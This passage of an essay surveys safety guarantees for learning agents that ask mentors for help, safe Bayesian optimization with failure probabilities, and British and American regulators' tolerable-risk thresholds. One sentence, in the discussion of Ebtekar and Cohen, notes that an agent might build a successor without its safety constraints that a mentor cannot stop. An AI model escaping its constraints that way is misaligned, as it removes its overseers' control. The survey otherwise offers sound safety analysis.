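One objection to local generalization is that danger can increase abruptly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar risks of cancer, but suppose the risk jumps at 3 millimetres. They reply that the two cases are then not similar, and that a better description of the patient would place them far apart. The agent only needs some way to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones. It does not need to know the better description or the value of L.

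The reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy but harder to check, because after any accident someone can say that the right description would have separated the fatal case from the familiar one. Adding numbers to the description also increases n, so regret falls more slowly. And the agent's measure of distance has to match the right description even if nobody has written it down. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm requires perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and that building one is a major open problem.

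Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every error. Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions can do so in general, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth states.

The algorithm must also be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's. If the mentor's policy is missing, Hedge may keep making errors on a fixed share of decisions. The familiarity check still limits the loss from each error, but the bound on the total loss then grows as T^((2n−1)/(2n+1)) instead of shrinking. A designer can guard against this by choosing a larger class, but that increases d. Computation also increases steeply, because the set of policies Hedge must track can grow exponentially with d.

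Plaut and colleagues say that assuming a known policy class is standard but limiting, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of recorded decisions, so that it would not have to ask the mentor about the whole range of situations.

### A list of possible worlds

An agent doesn't need a measure of similarity if it starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for such an agent in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes how the world works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best long-run reward still attainable, and must take an optimal action with at least a small probability in every state.

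The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. From time to time, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. But it takes an action only if the advisor might also take it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it lets the advisor decide. As long as the true hypothesis remains, the agent takes only actions that the advisor might really take, so it cannot enter a trap. The threshold shrinks as the agent plans further ahead, which makes it less likely to drop the true hypothesis.

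Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead, where each reward counts γ times as much as the one a step earlier. The regret is of order H^(3/4), and the agent delegates on the order of H^(1/4) decisions. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy instead of the advisor's, so a safe but mediocre advisor is enough for nearly optimal results. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent matches the mentor.

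In exchange, Kosoy's theorem requires a perfectly safe advisor and no longer applies if the advisor has any chance of entering a trap. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, by contrast, a mentor with a one-in-a-million risk adds one in a million to the agent's total. Kosoy also defines a trap as a loss of long-run reward, so a death that leaves future rewards unchanged does not count as one. The constant in Kosoy's regret bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so the list of hypotheses has to stay short.

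### Avoiding whatever has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds and does not require states to recur. The agent adds worlds to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst case across these worlds is best. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when its own worst case is zero reward forever.

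The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognize within certain limits of time and memory. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the probability that it ever causes E for the first time on its own initiative is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true world. To see where c comes from, imagine a rival world that is identical to the true one until E happens and pays nothing from then on. The agent initially gives this rival a weight of c × w. Until E happens, both worlds fit the evidence equally well, so no experience changes the ratio c between their weights. If β is close enough to 1, the rival stays among the worlds that the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The protection can fail if misleading evidence makes the true world look too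 improbable, and the formula bounds the probability of that.

Unlike Plaut and colleagues' regret bound, this limit does not depend on a horizon. It takes the form of a fixed failure probability δ, and the designers don't have to define the catastrophe. But nobody knows c or w for the real world, and w may be extremely small. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, after which the agent may give the true world a large weight. This would not improve c, since the agent cannot use uneventful experience to distinguish the true world from its rival. Cohen and Hutter guarantee performance at the mentor's level only as time goes to infinity, and the agent's calculations are intractable unless the list of worlds is very simple.

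*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for an enormous negative reward, which never occurs. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random for longer periods, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so the agent can learn from them.

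If the penalty is at least 2^(K + C), the agent never causes an event before one of its mentors does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant, the same for all events. The result has no failure probability, and unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, it does not get weaker if the real world is complicated. It holds because the agent gives some weight to worlds in which the event brings the penalty forever. That weight is smaller for events that take longer to describe, so the penalty must be larger. A still larger penalty prevents the agent from repeating an event that a mentor has caused a few times.

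The theorem is therefore strongest for catastrophes with short descriptions. A program that recognizes a pedestrian's death from camera images would be long, and each extra bit doubles the penalty required. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on how often the agent hands over to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to the penalty, so a large penalty could lead to frequent handovers.

Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. This comparison starts from the agent's own history, as it does for Mentee, so protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem. They list several limits. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. The mentors must remain safe even when they inherit a situation another policy created. The agent might also build a successor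 without the handcuffs, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### Without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut object that as AI systems multiply, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor. Their agent has no mentor but can always abstain, for a reward of zero. If it commits, it follows an existing policy, and its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The existing policy does well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a rate of at most L as the situation becomes less familiar.

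The agent draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each until the results show that committing there is harmful. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret is sublinear. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the regret grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) plus T times the probability that a situation lies outside the region. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent can't find out whether committing is worthwhile without risking an enormous loss.

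A harmless fallback is sometimes easy to provide. A delivery robot can stop safely on the pavement, for example, but stopping halfway across a road may be its most dangerous option.

The theorem also gives no bound on the probability of catastrophe, because the agent learns by taking losses. A single loss inside the trusted region can be as large as about L × ln T, so a robot that its owners plan to use for longer has a larger trusted region and accepts larger losses from its first day. In Plaut and colleagues' design with a mentor, by contrast, a longer horizon makes the robot more cautious from the start.

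Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given time horizon T, since any finite loss becomes tolerable if the horizon is long enough. They suggest that future work might instead use inescapable traps, which would remain catastrophic however long the agent ran.

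## What do the guarantees say about a deployment of finite length?

A company that wants to put the delivery robot on the street for a year needs a risk figure for that year. Plaut and colleagues proved a bound on the risk the robot adds to its mentor's, and this bound nearly gives such a figure because it is a formula in the horizon T. Up to a constant factor, the added risk is at most (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, where n is the number of values that describe a state, but nobody has measured d, L or σ for a real robot.

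### The mentor bound in numbers

The table below sets the hidden constant and d, L and σ all to 1. It illustrates how the formula behaves and is not an estimate for any machine.

| Planned decisions (T) | Limit on added risk, one number per state | Limit on added risk, ten numbers per state |
|---|---|---|
| 365,000 (one robot for a year) | 18% | none |
| 1.3 × 10^10 | 1% | none |
| 1.5 × 10^23 | one in a million | none |
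| 10^181 | about 2 × 10^−58 | one in a million |

If one number describes each state, the bound falls to 1% after roughly 10^10 decisions, which would take one robot 34,000 years. A fleet of 34,000 robots sharing a single learner could make that many in a year, but the 1% would then apply to the fleet as a whole. No fleet could make the 1.5 × 10^23 decisions needed to lower the bound to one in a million. If ten numbers describe each state, the bound stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until about 4 × 10^41 decisions.

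Less convenient constants make these horizons much longer. If d were 10 instead of 1, the horizon for a 1% bound would be more than 2,000 times longer, even with one number per state.

All these figures are upper limits, so a weak limit does not show that the agent is dangerous. The proof has to cover every payoff function that satisfies local generalization and every mentor policy in the class, including combinations chosen to make the robot fail. On ordinary streets the robot might be thousands of times safer than its bound, but its owners can't tell from the theorem whether it is.

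A longer deployment has a lower total risk because the designers choose the algorithm's settings to suit T. A robot planned for ten years relies on an earlier answer only if the earlier situation is four to five times closer to the present one than a robot planned for one year would require. This extra safety takes more of the mentor's time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the formula gives about 43,000 questions for the one-year plan and 295,000 for the ten-year plan, although the share of decisions that prompt a question falls from 12% to 8%.

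If we restore the logarithm and also set the greatest distance between states to 1, the limit on questions exceeds the number of decisions until T reaches about 40 million. At the horizon where the risk bound falls to 1%, the robot may still ask questions on half of its decisions.

### Fixing the horizon and the target

Suppose instead that the company chooses both the horizon T and a target δ for the added risk. Plaut and colleagues' more general theorem allows this through a free parameter, ε. It sets how close an earlier situation must be for the robot to rely on the answer it got there (within ε^(1/n)) and how often the robot asks at random (with probability 1/√(εT)). A smaller ε makes the robot safer but also makes it ask more often.

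With one number per state, and without constants or logarithms, the added risk is Tε². Setting this equal to δ gives ε = √(δ/T). The random questions then outnumber all the others, and the share of decisions on which the robot asks is about

1/√(εT) = (Tδ)^(−1/4).

For a million decisions and a target of one in a million, Tδ is 1 and the robot asks at every step, so the mentor makes all the decisions. For 10^10 decisions and the same target, the robot asks on a tenth of them, or a billion times. Over its year of 365,000 decisions, the delivery robot would ask about 130 questions a day for a target of 1%, about 230 a day for one in a thousand, and all 1,000 a day for one in a million.

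The formula therefore guarantees no savings in the mentor's time until the horizon exceeds 1/δ. That threshold rises steeply in more complicated situations. With n numbers per state, the share becomes (Tδ^n)^(−1/(2n+2)). With ten numbers and a target of one in a million, it drops below 1 only after 10^60 decisions. Another algorithm might need fewer questions, but the company could not use this theorem to promise both a tiny added risk and a mostly absent mentor.

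### Safe with probability 1 − δ

Other researchers state their guarantee for a finite run from the outset. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call a plan safe if the agent could return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, whenever someone recalled it. Their δ is the probability of a safe return, so their level of 0.98 is a failure probability of 2% in the sense used here. Deciding whether any plan meets the level is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, so they impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

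In one simulation, a rover explored 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. A safety level of 1.0 was impossible. At 0.98 the rover explored cautiously, and at 0.70 it removed nearly five times as much uncertainty about the terrain. A rover with no safety constraint learned less than either, because it soon got stuck in a crater. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and the safety level applies to each plan, so allowing a 2% chance of failure per plan does not limit the chance of failure over all 15,000 steps to 2%.

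SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, can cover a whole run with a single δ. It uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of trial results to search for a system's best setting in few trials. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeOpt's mechanism in detail.

Suppose engineers are choosing the delivery robot's cruising speed, and a trial counts as safe if the robot stays at least 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. They start from a speed they know to be safe. After each trial, a Gaussian process model estimates the clearance at every speed, with a standard deviation that is small near speeds the robot has tried and large far from them. SafeOpt then calculates an interval for each speed that extends β standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

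SafeOpt also keeps a list of safe speeds. To decide whether to add a new speed, it takes the lower end of the interval at a listed speed and subtracts the most that clearance could fall between the two speeds. If at least 50 centimetres remain, it adds the new speed. For example, if the lower end at 4 km/h is 80 centimetres and clearance never falls by more than 20 centimetres per km/h, SafeOpt adds every speed up to 5.5 km/h.

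The candidates for the next trial are the speeds on the list that might be the best and those where a good result would add more speeds. The algorithm tries the candidate whose result is most uncertain, updates the model, and repeats the process.

The robot tries only speeds on the list, so a trial can be unsafe only if some interval misses the true clearance or the assumed limit on the slope is wrong. The proof makes β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true clearance at every speed throughout the run. Because δ already covers any interval failure during the run, the risk does not accumulate from trial to trial.

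Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to a rover that has to travel between the places it measures, so every new place also needs a safe route in and a safe route back. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state. The proof requires a margin of √β standard deviations, where

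β = 2B + 300γ × log³(t/δ).

B limits how irregular the terrain can be, t is the number of measurements so far, and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide. If we set δ to 5% and γ to 1 and ignore B, the margin after 525 measurements is about 490 standard deviations, which is so wide that a rover using it would hardly move.

In their simulation on Martian terrain, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which by the same formula gives a margin of 1.4 standard deviations. They explain that this choice aims for safety in each iteration rather than over all iterations together. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe move. This is encouraging evidence about the method, but the theorem does not cover this simulation.

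### The levels researchers use

According to Fiedler and colleagues, all known implementations of SafeOpt and its relatives had replaced the β used in the safety proofs with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. When they set β to 2 and tested it on an artificial function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included at least one unsafe trial. When they used a valid formula for β with δ at 1%, and gave the algorithm the correct smoothness of the function, none of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial.

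The theorems hold for any δ between 0 and 1, so only the experiments use specific values. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses three failure probabilities. Its algorithm estimates the function's smoothness from data instead of relying on the user's guess. The experiments allow a 10% chance that this estimate is too low, a 1% chance that the intervals fail for other reasons, and a 1% chance that the statistical procedure behind the 10% figure fails. Together these permit a failure in about 12% of runs.

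The results were better than that. The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 artificial functions. The algorithm made no unsafe trial in six simulated control tasks or in 30 trials on a real pendulum. When SafeOpt was given too low a guess of the smoothness figure, it often broke the limit in the simulated tasks, for instance by crashing a lunar lander.

In a later paper, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) deal with measurement errors that do not follow a bell curve. They set the permitted failure probability, ν, to 10%, and the chance that this figure is itself wrong, κ, to 0.1%. None of 200 simulated trials on a robot arm was unsafe. They state their safety theorem for the whole run, but the noise bound it relies on may fail with probability ν in every round, which could mean about 20 failures in 200 rounds. This makes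 the 10% hard to read as a limit on the whole run. A trial can still be safe when the noise bound fails, so such failures would be consistent with the simulation results.

Some theorems explicitly cover only one round. The safety theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies to each iteration separately. In *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the candidate in each round is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^q, where q is the number of independent events that must all occur. If q is 1, δ is 5% and the rounds are independent, the guaranteed chance of completing 100 rounds without an unsafe trial is only 0.6%.

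The permitted chance of failure is at least 1% in all of these experiments. That is reasonable for a simulated arm or a laboratory pendulum, where a failure wastes an afternoon, but it would be hard to justify if a failure meant a fatal collision.

### Why a small δ looks cheap

Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million often takes few extra measurements, as with Murali and colleagues' rover. When the number of measurements grows in proportion to log(1/δ), it increases by a factor of only about 4.6, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0 and that of a million is 13.8.

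Engineers must know the shape of the noise to calculate the chance of rare errors from ordinary ones, without ever seeing a rare one. For bell-shaped noise, the chance of an error larger than z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), and an error larger than 4.75 standard deviations in the dangerous direction happens once in a million measurements. But if the noise follows Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve near the middle, an error that large happens about once in 5,900 measurements.

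Tokmak and colleagues ran a test with t-distributed noise of this kind, whose size also varied with the setting. Standard SafeOpt bounds led to unsafe trials, whereas their own did not. Their method draws m simulated errors from the noise distribution and uses the largest as its bound. In the simplest case, with one measured quantity in a single round, m has to satisfy

(1 − ν)^m ≤ κ.

In this formula, m is far more sensitive to ν than to κ. With ν at 10%, lowering κ from 5% to one in a million raises m from 29 to 132, the same factor of 4.6 as before. With κ at 0.1%, lowering ν from 10% to one in a million raises m from 66 to 6.9 million. So about a hundred more samples are enough to be very sure that errors exceed the bound less than a tenth of the time, but ensuring that they exceed it less than once in a million times takes millions. A computer can easily draw 6.9 million errors, but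 the engineers must have given it the right distribution, including the part they have never observed.

The smoothness assumption matters just as much. Fiedler and colleagues repeated their successful experiment with the same function and the same δ of 1%, but set the algorithm's value for the function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is, to 2.5 instead of 10. Of the 10,000 runs, 1,338 included an unsafe trial, more than 13 times the 1% allowed. They know of no way to derive a limit on this norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, and a very cautious guess can prevent the algorithm from exploring at all.

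Their alternative requires knowing the maximum slope and the maximum measurement error. A new setting is safe if the value measured at another setting, minus the largest possible error and the largest possible drop between the two settings, is still above the threshold. This guarantee has no δ because it cannot fail under its assumptions. Engineers can at least connect a maximum slope to something physical, such as how much further a robot travels before stopping when it goes faster, but either limit could still be wrong.

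Distribution-free methods make no assumptions about the shape of the noise, so they need a lot of data to bound the risk of rare events. In conformal prediction, for example, engineers might test a model that predicts the robot's clearance on m recorded encounters that were not in its training data. They measure how much each prediction overestimated the clearance and subtract the largest of these errors from every future prediction. If the next encounter comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the m + 1 errors. The chance that it is the largest, and so exceeds the margin, is therefore at most 1/(m + 1).

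For a δ of 5%, this takes 19 recorded encounters. For one in a million it takes 999,999, which is more than 50,000 times as many, instead of 4.6 times. The guarantee also covers only one encounter. To keep the total risk over 365,000 decisions at one in a million by dividing it equally among them, the engineers would need about 365 billion records, or a million years of one robot's work.

The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also depends on calibration data. It keeps the share of decisions that break a safety limit below an allowed rate, and returns to the standard of care when a new option looks too risky. In tests it stayed below that rate, while ordinary Bayesian optimization far exceeded it. Such a rate suits harms that a clinic can tolerate occasionally, since an allowed rate of 5% means up to five violations in every hundred decisions for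 as long as the system runs.

### Expected cost and the chance of any violation

Constrained decision processes build the safety requirement into the learning problem. Each action brings a reward and a cost, and the agent must maximize its reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. The algorithm of Wendl and colleagues does this with a cautious fallback policy, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the fallback. If the sum reaches the budget, it uses the fallback instead. The estimate adds extra cost wherever the agent's model of the world is uncertain, so more actions become available as the model improves.

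Making δ smaller does not change the budget, which is itself a permitted level of risk. The budget caps the probability of a fatal collision only if each fatal collision has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and later costs are not discounted. The expected cost then equals the expected number of fatal collisions, which is at least as high as the probability of one or more.

The connection weakens when the budget also covers lesser harms. If a near miss counts as 1 and a death as 1,000, a budget of 1 per trip allows either a near miss on every trip or a death on one trip in a thousand with no near misses. A limit on the probability of any violation does not distinguish a trip that ends with a bruised ankle from one that kills three people. Engineers who want to control the risk of death have to set a separate limit on it.

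Averages can also hide who is harmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who can each have surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Surgery at only the first stage gives a total of 29 and halves the rate of harm. An agent that maximized the average would choose surgery at both stages.

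A budget small enough to be acceptable when the harm is death would also change how Wendl and colleagues' agent behaves. With a budget of one in a million, until the model was nearly perfect, the margin added for uncertainty would alone exceed the budget almost everywhere, so the agent would follow its fallback policy on nearly every decision. Before the agent had learned anything, that policy would have to meet the budget under every model of the world that the engineers considered plausible.

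## How do regulators decide how much risk is tolerable?

Engineers who need a value for δ or a cost budget have to look outside learning theory. Safety regulators have been choosing such values for decades, and Britain's have explained their choices in unusual detail. Their reasoning starts from a law that doesn't specify a number.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) to mean that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Specialists call a risk that passes this test ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The test applies to ladders as well as reactors, but it doesn't set a maximum lawful probability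 for a reactor accident.

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public, experts and Parliament to debate. HSE did so in 1988. It later revised the guidelines to take account of Michael Barnes's findings at another inquiry, into a station planned at Hinkley Point. In the revised edition, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), HSE acknowledged that many experts thought the subject too difficult for most people, or feared that discussing it would only provoke objections. HSE replied that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk. It extended the approach from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

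### Three regions

HSE distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further if possible. They accept a risk when they take it more or less as it is. The framework has three regions. An activity in the unacceptable region has to become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. An activity in the tolerable region may continue as long as the risk is ALARP. For activities in the broadly acceptable region, the regulator doesn't usually ask for further reductions.

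HSE treated a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers. This was roughly the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, although some small groups, such as divers and demolition workers, ran higher risks. Over a 40-year career, it amounts to about a 4% chance of dying from the job. Barnes had suggested 1 in 5,000 as the average for a plant's workforce. HSE decided against using this as a limit because the average depends on which staff the operator counts, for example whether it includes those who never work with radiation.

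HSE thought the limit for the public should clearly be at least ten times lower, and chose 1 in 10,000 a year for any large industrial plant, which it noted happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. For new nuclear stations it followed Barnes in adopting a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, because a new station could broadly achieve that level and engineers could measure it.

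The broadly acceptable region begins at a risk of death of one in a million a year, for both workers and the public. HSE said this is about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't worry people or change how they behave. The 2001 document adds that people already face a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100, averaged over a lifetime, so another one in a million increases that risk by a ten-thousandth.

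All these figures are individual risks, meaning the yearly chance that one exposed person dies. HSE usually calculates them for a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site. Otherwise an employer could keep each worker's risk low by regularly replacing its workers.

A fleet of machines can meet a limit on individual risk and still kill people regularly. Suppose a delivery robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a pedestrian, spread evenly over the 10,000 people who use its streets. Each of them faces a yearly risk of one in ten million, well inside the broadly acceptable region. A thousand such robots in separate districts would leave each person's risk unchanged and kill about one person a year. HSE has another limit for single accidents that kill 50 or more people, but only the ALARP duty covers deaths that happen one at a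 time.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly fatality rate was 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 388,565 in services, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more than the limits. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of dying in a gas accident was 1 in 1.51 million, which is broadly acceptable, but HSE still took action against landlords who avoided the cost of simple safety checks. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres even though the historical risk was low. A company that achieves a risk of one in a million may therefore still face regulatory action.

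### How much must an employer spend?

In the tolerable region, the permitted risk depends on the cost of reducing it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases: spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Harder cases may need a cost-benefit analysis. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, expresses the test as a formula. An employer may reject a measure if

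costs / benefits > DF,

where the disproportion factor, DF, is greater than 1.

Suppose a chemical plant has a yearly chance of 10^-4, or one in 10,000, of an accident that would kill 100 people. A new safety system would reduce the chance to 10^-5 and would last for 30 years. The expected number of lives saved is

(10^-4 − 10^-5) × 100 × 30 = 0.27.

At £2 million per life, this is worth £540,000.

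The £2 million is a round figure that continues the upward trend in official values. HSE cited £660,000 in 1992 and used about £1 million in 2001. The value had risen to about £1.65 million by 2008, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for major chemical sites, and to £1.83 million by 2016. A value of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. HSE stresses that such a figure does not put a price on anyone's life.

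Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed the disproportion factor. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats the factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher risks to the public. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous industries, requires a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, near the broadly acceptable region, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region.

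HSE's limit for accidents with 50 deaths is one in 5,000 a year. If we halve it for 100 deaths, to one in 10,000, the plant in the example starts at that boundary. With a factor of 10, the operator must install the safety system unless it costs more than £5.4 million. The operator would therefore have to pay £3 million for it, even though that is more than five times the value of the benefit. At £8 million, inspectors would have to decide whether the cost was grossly disproportionate.

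Once the system is in place, another tenfold cut in risk, to one in a million a year, would save only 0.027 lives over 30 years and be worth £54,000. The plant is also further from the unacceptable region, so a lower factor applies. With a factor of 3, the operator could refuse to make the cut if it cost more than £162,000. Operators can therefore stop reducing risk when the next improvement becomes too expensive, which may leave two plants with identical hazards at different levels of risk.

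The result also depends on accounting rules. HSE discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, which reduces the £540,000 to about £430,000. An avoided evacuation or food ban counts as a benefit, and any savings to the operator reduce the cost. ONR allows an operator to count lost profits as a cost, but if the work only prolongs a planned shutdown, only the profits lost during the extra time count. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant.

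Most employers never do such a calculation. They follow good practice, meaning the precautions that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law for a given kind of hazard. A new technology may have no relevant good practice, in which case HSE expects employers to follow whatever does apply and then ask what more they could do. Developers of learning agents would be in this position and would have to compare risks and costs from first principles, although HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument.

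According to ONR, the ALARP duty applies in all three regions. If the owners of a delivery robot could halve its risk at almost no cost by slowing it down near schools, they would have to do so even if the risk was already below one in a million. A risk can be ALARP and still unacceptable if it remains above the limit after the operator has taken every reasonable precaution.

### One in a million

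HSE based its one in a million on the ordinary risks of life. The same figure arose separately in the United States, where regulators used it to interpret a legal requirement that meat contain "no" residue of certain drugs. Congress banned cancer-causing food additives in 1958, but in 1962 it allowed carcinogenic drugs in animal feed as long as approved tests found no residue in the meat. As the tests became more sensitive, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide how small a residue counted as none.

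Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had suggested in 1961 that a dose be considered virtually safe if it caused cancer in no more than one in 100 million of those exposed. No laboratory could test this directly. Even if none of 100 mice develops a tumour, the true risk at that dose could be as high as 4.5%, at the 99% confidence level they used. Mantel and Bryan started from this upper limit and calculated how far the dose had to fall to meet their definition, assuming that the risk declines along a bell curve of a fixed width. For the 100 mice, their method requires a dose about 8,000 times lower than the one tested.

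In 1973 the FDA proposed using both Mantel and Bryan's method and their permitted risk of one in 100 million. Its 1977 rule raised the permitted risk to one in a million, because the FDA thought the stricter level was too restrictive for the small gain in public health. The 1987 rule kept one in a million but assumed that risk falls only in proportion to the dose. On this assumption, the limit in the example of the 100 mice is 45,000 times lower than the dose tested. This is more than five times stricter than the limit from Mantel and Bryan's method, even though the FDA permitted a hundred times more risk. The strictness of a limit therefore depends on how the regulator calculates risk as well as on the probability it permits.

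The Environmental Protection Agency later used the figure for polluted land. Under its 1990 rules for the Superfund clean-up programme, an added cancer risk between 10^-4 and 10^-6 is generally acceptable, and 10^-6 is the starting point.

The American figures cover a lifetime, while HSE's cover a year. Over 70 years, one in a million a year adds up to about one in 14,000, close to the lenient end of the Environmental Protection Agency's range. A lifetime risk of one in a million is about one in 70 million a year. A risk quoted as "one in a million" without a time period could therefore be misread by a factor of 70.

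### Per hour, per year or per launch

Other regulators choose units to suit the activity. European and American guidance on certifying large aircraft sets failure probabilities per flight-hour. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals for reactors, expressed per year. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules for commercial space flight, known as Part 450, limit the risk from each launch. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as emergency shutdown controls. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

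| Activity | Limit or target | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft | 10^-9 per flight-hour | Each type of system failure that would be catastrophic |
| US reactor, sudden deaths | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 5 × 10^-7 per year | An average person living within a mile |
| US reactor, cancer deaths | 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about 2 × 10^-6 per year | An average person living within ten miles |
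| US rocket launch, individual | 10^-6 per launch | Death or serious injury of any one member of the public |
| US rocket launch, total | 10^-4 per launch | Expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public |
| Continuous safety function, SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 per hour | Dangerous failure of the function |
| Continuous safety function, SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 per hour | Dangerous failure of the function |

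The aircraft figure looks far stricter than the others, partly because it covers one type of failure for one hour. According to the official guidance, serious accidents historically happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together should happen at most once in 10 million flight-hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, which leaves a limit of 10^-9 per flight-hour for each. A passenger who flies 20 hours a year on an aircraft that just meets the total limit would face a yearly risk of about two in a million from such failures.

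Converting the other figures to yearly risks also brings them closer together. If a spaceport launched 100 rockets a year and the same neighbour faced the maximum allowed individual risk each time, that person's yearly risk would be one in 10,000, the same as HSE's upper limit for the public. A SIL 4 function that runs all year is allowed a probability of dangerous failure between about one in 114,000 and one in 11,000. Whether a failure kills anyone depends on who is nearby and what other protection they have.

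### Where the numbers come from

Regulators have relied on three main methods to decide how much risk is tolerable. They compare a new risk with risks people already run, copy a figure from another field, or weigh costs against benefits.

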